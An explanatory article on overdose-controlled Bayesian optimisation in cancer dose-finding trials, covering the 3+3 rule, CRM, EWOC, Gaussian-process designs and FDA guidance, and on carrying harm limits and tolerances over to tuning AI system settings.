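# Overdose-controlled Bayesian optimisation in dose-finding trials and its use for tuning AI systems safely

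## Searching for a good setting when some settings do harm

Overdose-controlled Bayesian optimisation is a method of finding a good setting by trial when some settings injure people. Bayesian optimisation (BO) repeatedly fits a probabilistic model to the results so far, uses the model to pick the next setting, and tries it. Overdose control keeps the search away from settings with a high probability of being too harmful. Statisticians built the combination for early drug trials, where the setting is a dose or a pair of doses. Engineers who adjust a parameter of an AI system already in use face the same kind of problem, because nobody knows the best setting in advance, each trial takes time and money, and a bad trial hurts someone.

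### The first trial of a cancer drug in people

Most new drugs go first to healthy volunteers. Cancer drugs are usually too toxic for that, so the first people to take one are patients whose cancer has not responded to standard treatment (Saxena, Rubens and colleagues, 2022, *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*). Such patients are rare and the trials are small. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed 256 of these first-stage ("phase I") trials from 2020 to 2022, and only 57% had enrolled 20 people or more.

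The trial starts at a low dose that animal studies suggest is safe. Doctors give it to a cohort, a group of about three patients who all get the same dose, and watch them through the first treatment cycle, typically 28 days according to *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications*. They count dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), side effects that the protocol defines in advance as severe enough to count against a higher dose. Usually that means grade 3 or above on a scale where grade 1 is mild and grade 5 is death. They then choose the next cohort's dose from a short list. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 197 trials in which the median number of doses was five.

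The doctors are looking for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the dose at which the probability of a DLT equals a preset limit, often 20% or 30%. They accept this much serious harm because, as O'Quigley and Zohar (2006) explain in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, a dose of classical chemotherapy that causes no toxicity probably does nothing to the tumour either. Underdosing someone with advanced cancer is therefore also a failure, so the guiding principle in Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu's *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009) is to avoid exposing too many patients to ineffective doses while preserving safety. The argument is weaker for newer targeted drugs, for which a higher dose is not always better. Since 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration has pressed companies to look for the dose with the best balance of benefit and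 risk, an effort that Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) trace in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*.

### How doctors choose the next dose

The traditional method is the 3+3 rule. Investigators treat three patients at a dose. If none has a DLT, they move up one dose. If one has a DLT, they treat three more at the same dose and move up only if none of the new three has one. Once two patients at a dose have had DLTs, the investigators stop and name the dose below as the MTD.

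This design needs no computer, and its error rates are easy to calculate. Saxena and colleagues give the probability that a dose passes as (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the true probability of a DLT at that dose. The first term is the probability of no DLTs in the first cohort, and the second is the probability of one DLT followed by a second cohort with none. A dose therefore passes 31% of the time when *p* is 40%, which most trials would regard as too toxic, and fails 29% of the time when *p* is 20%, which most would accept.

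O'Quigley and Zohar call the rule "memoryless" because it chooses the next dose using only the results from patients at the current one, ignoring those from every other dose. Wheeler and colleagues add that investigators never state a target DLT rate, so the recommended dose may carry a risk they would not have accepted. Despite these criticisms, about 74% of the trials in Li and colleagues' review used the rule. Its share is falling, though. Riviere and colleagues cite a survey of protocols from 2021 to 2024 that put it at 40%, compared with 32% for the Bayesian optimal interval design, a newer method that compares the DLT rate at the current dose with cutoffs calculated in advance.

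The continual reassessment method (CRM), which O'Quigley and two colleagues proposed in 1990, uses all the results at once. Before the trial, the doctors guess the DLT probability for each dose. A curve with one or two adjustable parameters runs through the guesses and always rises with dose. Each new result shifts the curve, and the next patient gets the dose whose estimated DLT probability is closest to the target.

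O'Quigley and Zohar work through a simulated trial with six doses and a target DLT risk of 20%. None of three patients had a DLT at dose 1, none of three at dose 2, and two of three at dose 3. The estimated risks for those doses were then 10.1%, 14.9% and 31.6%, so the tenth patient got dose 2. That patient tolerated it, which lowered the estimates for all three doses, to 7.0%, 13.3% and 29.5%. After 16 patients the method correctly settled on dose 2, with an estimated risk of 21% against a true 22%. The 90% confidence interval ran from 7% to 39%, so the results were still consistent with a risk nearly twice the target.

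The extra information improves dose selection in simulations. Xu, Zhang and Mu (2022), in *A dose-finding design for phase I clinical trials*, simulated trials of 30 patients in ten cohorts of three. With a 20% toxicity target, the 3+3 rule picked the right dose 37.5% of the time on average, and the CRM 53.3%. With a 30% target, the figures were 32.0% and 56.4%.

A fitted curve can move the search a long way on very little evidence. Wheeler and colleagues describe a real leukaemia trial with five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg/m² a day. Three patients took the lowest dose without a DLT, and the model then recommended the highest dose, twelve times as much, for the next three. The doctors refused and gave 3 mg/m². The trial ended at 5 mg/m², where four of twelve patients had DLTs, in line with its 33% target. Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau (2015) note in *Statistical controversies in clinical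 research* that the CRM is also very sensitive to a DLT early in the trial. In simulations, it overdoses slightly more patients than the 3+3 rule does. In published trials, however, an average of nine patients were treated above the MTD under 3+3 and similar rules, compared with four under the CRM, though investigators may have reserved the CRM for particular kinds of drug. Worry about overdosing led other statisticians to develop a variant called escalation with overdose control, which bars any dose whose probability of exceeding the MTD is above a preset tolerance.

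No rule does very well with so few patients. Paoletti and colleagues report that the chance of picking the correct MTD was usually below 60% for every method in the simulations they reviewed. They blame the sample size and the crude outcome more than the rules. In a database of 54 trials, doctors had reported 25,000 adverse events possibly related to treatment, but only 161 DLTs counted towards the MTD. The choice of rule still matters. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* cites a reanalysis of 22 trials that had used 3+3, in which the CRM would have chosen the published MTD only 55% of the time.

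### Gaussian processes and the choice of the next trial

A posterior probability is the probability of something given the data and what one assumed before seeing them. The harm limit is the highest acceptable rate or mean level of harm. The posterior probability that matters most for overdose control is the excess probability, which is the probability that harm at a setting is above this limit. An excess probability of 10% means there is a one in ten chance that the setting's true harm rate is over the limit, not that one person in ten gets hurt. With a limit of 20%, a setting with an excess probability near zero may still harm almost one person in five.

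The CRM calculates its posterior probabilities from a curve of fixed form. A Gaussian process (GP) is a more flexible model, a probability distribution over functions whose main assumption is that nearby settings give similar results. A parameter called the length-scale controls how quickly that similarity fades with distance. The GP's predictions become less certain farther from settings that have already been tried. This flexibility helps with two drugs because, as Wang and Love (2026) point out in *Bayesian Optimization for Dose Finding with Two Agents*, raising one drug while lowering the other may not reduce toxicity, so the combinations no longer have a single known order from least to most toxic.

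An acquisition function then scores each candidate setting, and the search tries the highest-scoring one. The most common choice, according to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), is expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. A simpler score is the probability of an improvement. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes expected improvement as more satisfying because it also accounts for the size of the gain.

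Take an invented system with a dial from 0 to 10. The harm limit is a mean harm score of 20, and the best usefulness score so far is 50, at position 4. One GP for harm and another for usefulness might give these predictions, each with its standard deviation:

| Dial position | Predicted harm | Excess probability | Predicted usefulness | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 ± 2 | under 0.1% | 49 ± 2 | 0.4 |
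| 5 | 14 ± 4 | 7% | 54 ± 4 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 17 ± 6 | 31% | 56 ± 12 | 8.4 |

Plain Bayesian optimisation tries position 7 next, largely because the usefulness there is so uncertain that it might turn out very high. Overdose control limits the next trial to an admissible set, which contains only the settings whose excess probability is no higher than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 25%, position 7 is not admissible, so the search tries position 5 instead. The result at 5 will narrow the harm prediction at 7, which may become admissible later.

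Machine-learning researchers have long used plain Bayesian optimisation. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) applied it to tuning learning algorithms, where a bad trial wastes computing time but doesn't injure anyone. *Bayesian Optimization for Personalized Dose-Finding Trials with Combination Therapies* (2023) applied it to drug combinations but assumed minimal toxicity at every dose, so any dose was acceptable to try. Willard, Golchi and Moodie (2024) dropped that assumption in *Bayesian Optimization for Identification of Optimal Biological Dose Combinations* and fitted separate Gaussian processes to efficacy and toxicity.

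### Three aims that people confuse

A search can be called "safe" because its final choice is within the harm limit, because it runs few trials above the limit, or because it runs none above it. A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

The trial of the experimental cancer drug AZD3514 gives a small example from real data. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016), in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, reran the trial on paper under the 3+3 rule and six versions of the CRM. Every method found the same MTD, so comparing only the final choices would have shown no difference between them. But the 3+3 rule put six patients on doses that were too low and six on toxic ones, and each version of the CRM reduced both numbers, as James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021) recall in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method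 models*.

The clearest evidence comes from simulations by Wang and Love. They simulated a two-drug trial for sleep apnoea 200 times in each of two patient groups, changing only the acquisition function. Each run had 36 participants to assign after four initial observations. One function favoured combinations whose toxicity was uncertain and close to the limit. It put 27.08% of participants on combinations above the limit, but only 11.85% of its final choices were above it. A second function favoured the combination whose results were expected to most raise the predicted efficacy of the final choice. It put fewer participants above the limit (17.92%), but more of its final choices were above it (18.80%). On all four simulated response surfaces, the first function exposed more participants to combinations above the limit but chose such combinations less often at the end. Which function is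 safer therefore depends on whether the aim is to protect the participants or the later patients who will get the chosen dose.

A safe final choice does not always require putting more participants above the limit. Expected improvement weighted by the probability of meeting the limit did better than the other two functions on both measures, with 15.10% of participants and 10.50% of final choices above the limit. However, its chosen combinations were less effective, preventing 6.72 breathing interruptions an hour, compared with 7.36 and 7.46 for the other two.

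Safe exploration aims to avoid all trials above the limit. *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) contains a proof that its computed doses meet the limits with at least a chosen probability, provided that the GP's error bounds hold. This is a strong assumption when the GP is based on only a handful of observations. People can also still be harmed at a setting within the limit. Conventional cancer trials do not try to avoid every dose above the limit. The 3+3 rule cannot identify an MTD until two patients at one dose have had DLTs, and 48% of the dose-escalation trials in Li and colleagues' review ended without reaching an MTD.

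### From doses to AI settings

The parts of the two problems correspond roughly as follows.

| Role in the search | Cancer trial | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What one chooses | Dose or dose combination | Value of an adjustable parameter |
| Who or what undergoes a trial | Patient | Session, or the person it affects |
| Harm | Dose-limiting toxicity | Harmful outcome, defined in advance |
| Benefit | Efficacy | Usefulness |
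| Where the search starts | Starting dose, often from animal studies | Current configuration |
| Group between model updates | Cohort of about three patients | Batch of sessions or tasks |

Dose-finding and AI tuning are similar in form, but the similarity is easy to overstate. Trial patients have agreed to take part, receive a known dose and see doctors who check for DLTs. The person harmed by an AI session may not be the user and may never report the harm. The 3+3 rule and the CRM also assume that toxicity rises with dose, whereas harm from an AI system need not rise with the parameter being tuned.

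On the clinical side, Riviere and colleagues observe that statisticians have tested many of the newer designs mainly in simulation. GP-based designs are rare even among these. In the review, they share a category with several other unusual approaches, and the whole category makes up 4.9% of the new designs. No one appears to have published a use of GP-based designs on a language model, so any claim that they would work there rests on assumptions. The open questions are which parts of the clinical procedure carry over, and what would have to be true of an AI system and its harms for them to do so.

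## Setting the harm limit and the tolerance for exceeding it

Someone has to set the harm limit and the tolerance for exceeding it before an overdose-controlled search can start. The two are easy to confuse because both are probabilities, often of similar size. For example, a cancer trial might have a harm limit of 30% and a tolerance of 25%.

The harm limit is a judgement about how many patients may suffer a DLT for the sake of a chance at shrinking the tumour. Because doctors are unsure of each dose's DLT rate, they must also choose a tolerance, which is the highest probability of exceeding that limit they will accept. If they could treat thousands of patients at every dose, the excess probability at almost every dose would end up near 0 or near 1. A tolerance of 10% would then usually lead to the same decisions as one of 60%, though the harm limit would matter as much as before. With only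 three patients at a dose, its DLT rate is very uncertain, and the choice of tolerance strongly affects the decisions.

### What three or six patients can show

Suppose the harm limit for a single dose is 30% and the doctors begin with a uniform prior, meaning that they consider every DLT rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *r* DLTs in *n* patients, the excess probability equals the chance of getting *r* or fewer heads in *n* + 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. The excess probability is 0.7⁴ = 0.24 after three patients without a DLT, and 0.7⁷ + 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶ = 0.33 after one DLT in six patients. A second DLT among the six adds 21 × 0.3² × 0.7⁵, raising it to 0.65.

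| DLTs so far | Excess probability | Tolerance of 0.25 | Tolerance of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patients yet | 0.70 | barred | admitted |
| 0 in 3 | 0.24 | admitted | admitted |
| 1 in 3 | 0.65 | barred | admitted |
| 2 in 3 | 0.92 | barred | barred |
| 0 in 6 | 0.08 | admitted | admitted |
| 1 in 6 | 0.33 | barred | admitted |
| 2 in 6 | 0.65 | barred | admitted |
| 3 in 6 | 0.87 | barred | admitted |
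| 4 in 6 | 0.97 | barred | barred |

A tolerance of 0.25 is strict. It rules out a dose at which one patient in six (17%) had a DLT, even though the 3+3 rule would move up to the next dose. Once a patient has had a DLT, the dose is allowed only after seven others have tolerated it. A tolerance of 0.9 is loose enough to allow a dose at which half the patients had DLTs. That would be reckless for moving up, but it makes more sense for abandoning a dose, since doctors want to be nearly sure it is too harmful first. Some trials therefore use a low tolerance for choosing doses and a high one for stopping, and one Gaussian-process design has cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.9.

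The first row of the table shows that with a uniform prior and a tolerance of 0.25, no untried dose is admissible, so the trial could not begin. Real designs avoid this by starting at a dose that animal studies support and by linking the doses through a curve or a Gaussian process, so that good results at one dose lower the excess probability at the next.

Doctors who lower the harm limit are less willing to accept DLTs, but their attitude to uncertainty stays the same unless they also change the tolerance. They still need more evidence under the lower limit. If the limit is 20% instead of 30%, three patients without a DLT leave an excess probability of 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and it takes six such patients to get below 0.25.

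### The dose that EWOC picks

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced escalation with overdose control (EWOC) in 1998. Like the CRM, it assumes that the probability of a DLT rises with dose along a curve of fixed form. The original curve is logistic, so the probability at dose *x* is exp(β₀ + β₁*x*) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁*x*)), with β₁ above zero. As Tighiouart and Rogatko explain in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (2010), the designers rewrote β₀ and β₁ in terms of the MTD and the probability of a DLT at the starting dose, which doctors find easier to think about.

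The first patient gets the lowest dose, and a DLT at that point ends the trial. Otherwise the statistician updates the probability distribution of the MTD. *H*(*x*) is the posterior probability that the MTD is below *x*. Because the DLT rate rises with dose, the MTD is below *x* exactly when the DLT rate at *x* is over the limit, so *H*(*x*) is the excess probability at *x*. The next patient gets the dose at which *H*(*x*) = α, which is the highest dose that EWOC's tolerance α allows. EWOC's designers call α the feasibility bound.

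This dose also minimises an expected loss. Suppose that giving dose *x* when the MTD is γ costs

- α(γ − *x*) if the dose is too low, and
- (1 − α)(*x* − γ) if it is too high.

If we raise the dose very slightly from *x*, then with probability 1 − *H*(*x*) the MTD is still higher, and the loss falls by α per unit of dose. With probability *H*(*x*) the dose was already too high, and the loss grows by 1 − α per unit. The expected change per unit is therefore (1 − α)*H*(*x*) − α(1 − *H*(*x*)), which simplifies to *H*(*x*) − α. Raising the dose reduces the expected loss while *H*(*x*) is below α and increases it once *H*(*x*) is above α, so the best dose is the one where *H*(*x*) = α.

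With a bound of α, the loss from an overdose is (1 − α)/α times the loss from an underdose of the same size. This ratio is 3 for a bound of 0.25, 9 for 0.10 and 1 for 0.50. Tighiouart and Rogatko suggest that the ratio might be a meaningful way to choose the bound.

The loss is only a rough measure of harm, because it counts units of dose rather than injured people. The loss from giving 20 mg too much is twice the loss from giving 10 mg too much, even if toxicity climbs steeply and the second 10 mg causes most of the harm. The probability of exceeding the limit also leaves out how severe the excess would be. Two doses can each have a 20% probability of exceeding a 30% limit, although one would harm 35% of patients if it did and the other would harm 80%.

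One of the first EWOC trials tested 5-fluorouracil at doses from 140 to 425 mg/m², with a target DLT rate of one in three and a bound of 0.25. The prior for the MTD was uniform over that range, and the absence of a DLT at the lowest dose did not change it, so the second patient's dose was a quarter of the way up, at 211 mg/m². Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, simulated a trial with this set-up and a true MTD of 300 mg/m². No patient had a DLT until the eleventh, who received 336 mg/m². By then four patients in a row had received more than the MTD. Seventeen of the 40 simulated patients had DLTs, a higher share than the target, and the last one received only 214 mg/m². The bound stayed at 0.25 throughout, but it only limits the model's probability, calculated before each patient is treated, that the next dose exceeds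 the MTD, and does not cap the number of overdoses or DLTs over a whole trial.

Most trials have a short list of doses, so the calculated dose usually falls between two of them. *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) suggests either rounding down, which puts safety first, or rounding to the nearest dose, which explores the list faster. If the nearest dose is the higher one, rounding to it raises the probability of exceeding the harm limit above the stated tolerance, so anyone judging a protocol should check which rounding rule it uses.

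### A rule that only bars doses

The Bayesian logistic regression model uses the same idea to rule out doses. It sets the log odds of a DLT at dose *d* to log *a* + *b* log(*d*/*d*\*), where *d*\* is a reference dose. *Phase I dose-escalation oncology trials with sequential multiple schedules* describes setting *d*\* to the expected MTD and centring the prior for *a* on odds of one to two, a DLT probability of one in three. The investigators then divide possible DLT rates into underdosing, target and overdosing bands. A dose passes the overdose rule only if the posterior probability that its DLT rate lies in the overdosing band is below the tolerance.

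The harm limit here is the top of the target band rather than a single target rate. *A Phase Ib, open-label, dose-finding study of alpelisib in combination with paclitaxel* set the limit at a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) rate of 35% and the tolerance, the allowed probability of exceeding that limit, at 25%. *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, a trial of an antibody that directs immune cells at tumours, also kept the probability of overdosing below 25%. Its investigators chose from the doses the model allowed, after weighing the model's recommendation together with laboratory results, drug levels in the blood and other data.

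This kind of filter suits a Gaussian process better than EWOC's original rule does, because that rule needs a single dose at which the excess probability reaches the tolerance. If harm can rise, fall and rise again, there may be several such doses or none, but the filter can still be applied by calculating the excess probability at each dose and excluding those where it exceeds the tolerance.

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that also used a tolerance of 25%, with a harm limit of 33%. The trials of these three quite different drugs all used the same tolerance, which looks more like a convention than three separate judgements that overdosing is three times as bad as underdosing.

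Harm limits vary more, depending on how serious the harm is. Tighiouart and Rogatko set the target rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) fairly high when the DLT is reversible or non-fatal, and low when it is life-threatening. Their later paper, *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (2024), cites trials with targets of 10%, 25% and 33%.

### Raising the tolerance during a trial

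Many investigators start with a low tolerance and raise it as results come in. Early on, nobody knows where the MTD is, and a low tolerance guards against a dose far above it. But if the tolerance stays well below 0.5, the final estimate of the MTD can be much higher than any dose a patient received. In the trial of the drug R115777, Tighiouart, Rogatko and their colleagues raised the tolerance from 0.3 to 0.5 in small steps. After 33 patients, the next dose would have been 328 mg/m², and the 95% interval for the MTD was still wide, from 160.5 to 536.1 mg/m².

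Tighiouart and Rogatko cite simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih in which trials with a rising bound found the MTD faster than trials with a fixed one. With either kind of bound, fewer patients received doses above the MTD than under the CRM versions compared.

However, a rising bound can break a property called coherence. A design is coherent if it never raises the dose straight after a patient has a DLT and never lowers it straight after a patient has none. EWOC with a fixed bound is coherent. A DLT makes lower values of the MTD more plausible, so the excess probability at every dose stays the same or goes up, and the dose at which it equals 0.25 cannot be higher than before. But raising the bound at the same time permits a higher dose. Wheeler proved that a large enough increase will send the next patient to a higher dose despite the DLT, unless the data have already ruled out any MTD above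 the current dose.

The bound need not rise very much to raise the dose after a DLT. In Wheeler's simulated 5-fluorouracil trial, a DLT in the second patient would have led to a higher dose only if the bound had jumped from 0.25 to 0.50. By the twenty-fourth patient, a bound of 0.30 was enough. Real trials have used steps of 0.04 or 0.05. Each DLT shifts the curve less as results accumulate, so late increases in the bound are more likely to raise the dose after a DLT than early ones. A confident prior also makes the curve shift less, from the start of the trial. With strong priors, an average bound of 0.30 was enough to raise the dose after a DLT in the tenth patient.

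Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, repaired the problem by letting only good results raise the bound. Their bound for the next patient is

α = min{0.50, α_min + (0.50 − α_min) × *m*/*S*}

where α_min is the starting bound, *m* is the number of patients after the first who have not had a DLT, and *S* is the number of such patients needed to reach 0.50. For a trial of 40 patients with a one-in-three target, they set *S* to 12⅔, so that the bound reaches 0.50 about halfway through on average. Starting from 0.25, each patient without a DLT adds roughly 0.02. A DLT adds nothing, and the proof of coherence for a fixed bound still works with a small extension. In simulations with ten different toxicity curves, this version chose the MTD better than the original EWOC on most of them, and about as well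 as the rising bounds that can be incoherent.

The 2024 paper by Tighiouart and Rogatko describes a trial of the cancer drug DZ-002 that still raises the bound by 0.05 each time the investigators calculate a new dose, from 0.1 up to 0.5. The paper's coherence theorem compares doses chosen with the same bound, so it does not cover these steps. In the early sequences that the paper works through, a DLT above the minimum dose still lowers the next dose, and the theorem applies again once the bound reaches 0.5. Neither the theorem nor the worked sequences cover the doses in between.

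### What the FDA has accepted and refused

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed several EWOC trials before it refused one in June 2012. The protocol was for a drug called OVI-117, at any dose between 130 and 3,500 mg/m². Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015), in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*, reproduce the agency's objections. It wanted:

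- a stated amount of drug for each dose level;
- at least three patients per level once anyone had a grade 2 side effect;
- no increase of more than 100% at any time, or of more than 50% after the first grade 2 side effect;
- no escalation from a level where a third or more of the patients had DLTs, "even if the model recommends it".

The investigators had to switch to accelerated titration. This design treats one patient per dose and raises the dose in large steps until the first grade 2 side effect, then continues in smaller steps, much like the 3+3 rule.

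Rogatko and colleagues responded by simulating 1,000 trials per design in each of nine scenarios. They compared six versions of accelerated titration with EWOC and with a variant of EWOC that also uses data on grade 2 side effects. Both EWOC designs gave more patients a dose within 15% of the true MTD in every scenario. Under three of the accelerated designs, nearly half the patients had DLTs when the MTD was near the bottom of the range.

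That last result is weaker than it looks, because those three designs started at a dose of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also the true MTD in that scenario, so their first increase was bound to be an overdose. EWOC started at 0, and the accelerated designs that started at 0.01 did not have the problem. Rogatko also helped invent EWOC, and in the main comparison the simulated patients followed the same type of curve that the EWOC designs assumed, although the team did test others. EWOC's advantage in the number of well-dosed patients is more convincing, since it held across all the scenarios.

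The study also left out the obvious compromise of EWOC with the FDA's limits on top, which is close to what the DZ-002 trial used. The FDA capped each increase at double the current dose, and the investigators added their own cap of 20% of the dose range, which is stricter above about 2.8 mg/kg. The protocol also ends the trial if the probability that the lowest dose exceeds the harm limit reaches 0.8. After one patient had no significant side effects at 0.8 mg/kg, EWOC recommended a second dose much higher than 1.6 mg/kg, even with a tolerance of 0.1, and the FDA's cap limited it to 1.6 mg/kg. This is a good reason to combine any rule that depends on a model with a simple limit on step size.

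By 2026 the FDA was treating Bayesian dose-finding as ordinary. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), names the CRM and the Bayesian logistic regression model among designs for finding the MTD, and cites Tighiouart and Rogatko's review of EWOC. Its short passage on cancer dose-finding gives no tolerance. Most of the document is about showing that a drug works, for which it describes a criterion of the form Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*, where *d* is the size of the benefit, *a* is the smallest benefit worth having and *c* is the required probability. *a* and *c* are the same kinds of number as the harm limit and the tolerance, applied to benefit.

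The FDA describes several ways to choose these numbers. A company can adjust *c* until simulated trials give an acceptable rate of false positives. It can choose the numbers to minimise an expected loss, as EWOC does. Or it can interpret the posterior probability directly, which the FDA considers appropriate when the prior accurately summarises what people knew beforehand. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, takes the central message to be that companies must justify their choices with explicit criteria, thoughtful priors and an advance check of how the design performs.

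The prior matters most in small trials. Three patients without a DLT gave an excess probability of 0.24 under a uniform prior. Adding the weight of two earlier patients, one of whom had a DLT, to that prior raises the probability to 0.42, so the dose is no longer admissible at a tolerance of 0.25. A tolerance therefore means little without a stated and justified prior.

The FDA's move away from the MTD also affects the harm limit. Its final guidance on cancer drug doses, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), notes that patients may take targeted drugs for months or years, and that a mild side effect such as persistent diarrhoea can make them stop. A harm limit on severe toxicity in the first cycle misses these effects. The FDA asks investigators to set stopping rules in advance and state clearly what they will do if toxicity is too high. It lets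 the acceptable percentage vary with the drug, the disease and the stage of development. A newer draft, *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026), is open for comment until 11 January 2027. It includes recommendations on dose escalation, according to The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026).

### Choosing the numbers for an AI system

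There is no published precedent for setting the harm limit or the tolerance for exceeding it in language models, so both choices have to be justified by the clinical reasoning. The clinical values should not be reused, however. A cancer patient may accept a one-in-three chance of a severe side effect because the same drug might shrink the tumour, but someone harmed by an AI session may get nothing in return.

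As in clinical trials, the harm limit for an AI system can be based on how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone. A wrong answer that makes a customer phone again can have a much higher limit than one that leads someone to miss their medicine. The current configuration's harm rate is also a useful reference. If the limit is above that rate, the search is allowed to make things worse, which the team would have to defend openly. If the limit is below it, the current configuration may itself be inadmissible, which is a problem even before the search begins.

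The team must also specify whose harm rate the limit applies to. In a trial of the drug naptumonab estafenatox, Tighiouart and Rogatko found that assigning doses without accounting for an important predictor of toxicity led to severe side effects in a high share of patients and too low a dose for many others. An AI setting could likewise be within the limit on average but well over it for some groups, such as children or people writing in a second language.

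The tolerance can be set with a version of EWOC's loss argument that doesn't assume harm rises with the setting. Suppose that trying a setting over the limit is *k* times as bad as passing up one within it. If a setting has probability *p* of being over the limit, trying it is worthwhile when *kp* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is below 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3 this gives 0.25 again, and with *k* = 19 it gives 0.05. A team that wants a tolerance of 0.25 should be prepared to say that exposing a batch of users to a setting over the limit is only three times as bad as missing one within it.

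A strict tolerance also delays many AI systems less than it delays a trial. With a harm limit of 30% and a uniform prior, lowering the tolerance from 0.25 to 0.05 means that eight patients must tolerate a dose instead of three, which can add months. For an AI system with a harm limit of 5%, the same change raises the number of harmless sessions required from 27 to 58. A busy service completes that many in minutes, so if it can detect the harm quickly, there is little reason to copy the clinical tolerance of 0.25.

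Someone who answers to the people at risk should set the harm limit, not the team whose success depends on the usefulness score. Engineers can simulate the effects of a given tolerance, but the person who sets the harm limit should also choose *k*, because its value is a judgement about other people's injuries. Both numbers, and any schedule for raising the tolerance, should be in writing before the first trial, with a rule that the tolerance never goes up straight after a harmful result.

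## Fitting a Gaussian process to a handful of harm observations

A Gaussian process (GP) uses the results at each dose to estimate harm at the others, without fixing the shape of the harm curve in advance. With only a few patients, though, its estimates depend heavily on the modeller's initial assumptions about how harmful each dose is and how quickly harm can change between doses.

### Yes-or-no harm

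If each of *n* patients at dose *x* either has a DLT, with probability π(*x*), or doesn't, the number of DLTs follows a binomial distribution. The likelihood of seeing *r* of them is proportional to π(*x*)^*r* (1 − π(*x*))^(*n* − *r*). The same formula would fit *r* harmful sessions out of *n* with an AI system. However, it assumes that observations are independent, and twenty sessions with one user are not.

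A GP can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Seno, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation*, therefore put the GP on the log odds of a DLT:

*f*(*x*) = logit π(*x*) = log(π(*x*) / (1 − π(*x*)))

A DLT probability of 50% corresponds to *f* = 0, and a probability of 30% corresponds to *f* = −0.85. Statisticians call *f* the latent curve because nobody observes it directly.

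The GP has two ingredients. The mean function *m*(*x*) is the best guess at the latent curve before the trial. The kernel is a formula for how strongly the curve's values at two doses vary together. Seno and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel,

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = σ² exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / (2ℓ²))

where σ is the standard deviation of the latent curve at any one dose and ℓ is the length-scale. They rescale the doses to run from 0 to 1, so five dose levels sit at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With a length-scale of 1, the correlation is 0.97 between neighbouring doses and 0.61 between the lowest and the highest. With a length-scale of 0.25, it is 0.61 between neighbours and almost zero between the extremes.

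The kernel describes departures from the mean function. If the lowest dose turns out to be less toxic than the doctors guessed, a long length-scale lowers the estimated toxicity of every dose, while a short one lowers it only for nearby doses.

Bayes' theorem combines this prior with the DLT counts to give a posterior distribution. The posterior has no simple formula, so Seno and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a large sample of curves from it. The excess probability at a dose is then the share of sampled curves that lie above the limit at that dose (−0.85 for a 30% limit). Sampling is slow when a team must simulate thousands of trials to check a design, and Seno and colleagues mention faster approximations for that purpose.

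### Getting a prior mean from two judgements

Before a first trial, doctors rarely know enough to guess the toxicity of every dose. Seno and colleagues ask them for only two numbers: the probability that the lowest dose is clearly too toxic, and the probability that the highest dose is clearly below the limit. "Clearly" means by more than a small margin. With a harm limit of 30% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the lowest dose is clearly too toxic if its DLT rate is above 35%, and the highest is clearly below the limit if its rate is under 25%. Seno and colleagues suggest 10% for both probabilities when no earlier trials can guide the doctors.

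The latent curve has a normal distribution at each dose, and 10% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. Each judgement therefore determines one prior mean. With a latent standard deviation of 1.35 (1.354 before rounding), the calculation is:

- lowest dose: logit(0.35) − 1.28 × 1.354 = −0.619 − 1.735 = −2.35
- highest dose: logit(0.25) + 1.28 × 1.354 = −1.099 + 1.735 = 0.64

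The means for the other doses lie on a straight line between these two values. The table below also gives the excess probabilities under this prior, with the standard deviation fixed at 1.354 and the length-scale at 1.

| Dose level | Prior latent mean | Same, as a DLT rate | Excess probability before the trial | After 3 patients at level 1 without a DLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.35 | 9% | 13% | 4% |
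| 2 | −1.61 | 17% | 29% | 15% |
| 3 | −0.86 | 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 4 | −0.11 | 47% | 71% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 65% | 86% | 82% |

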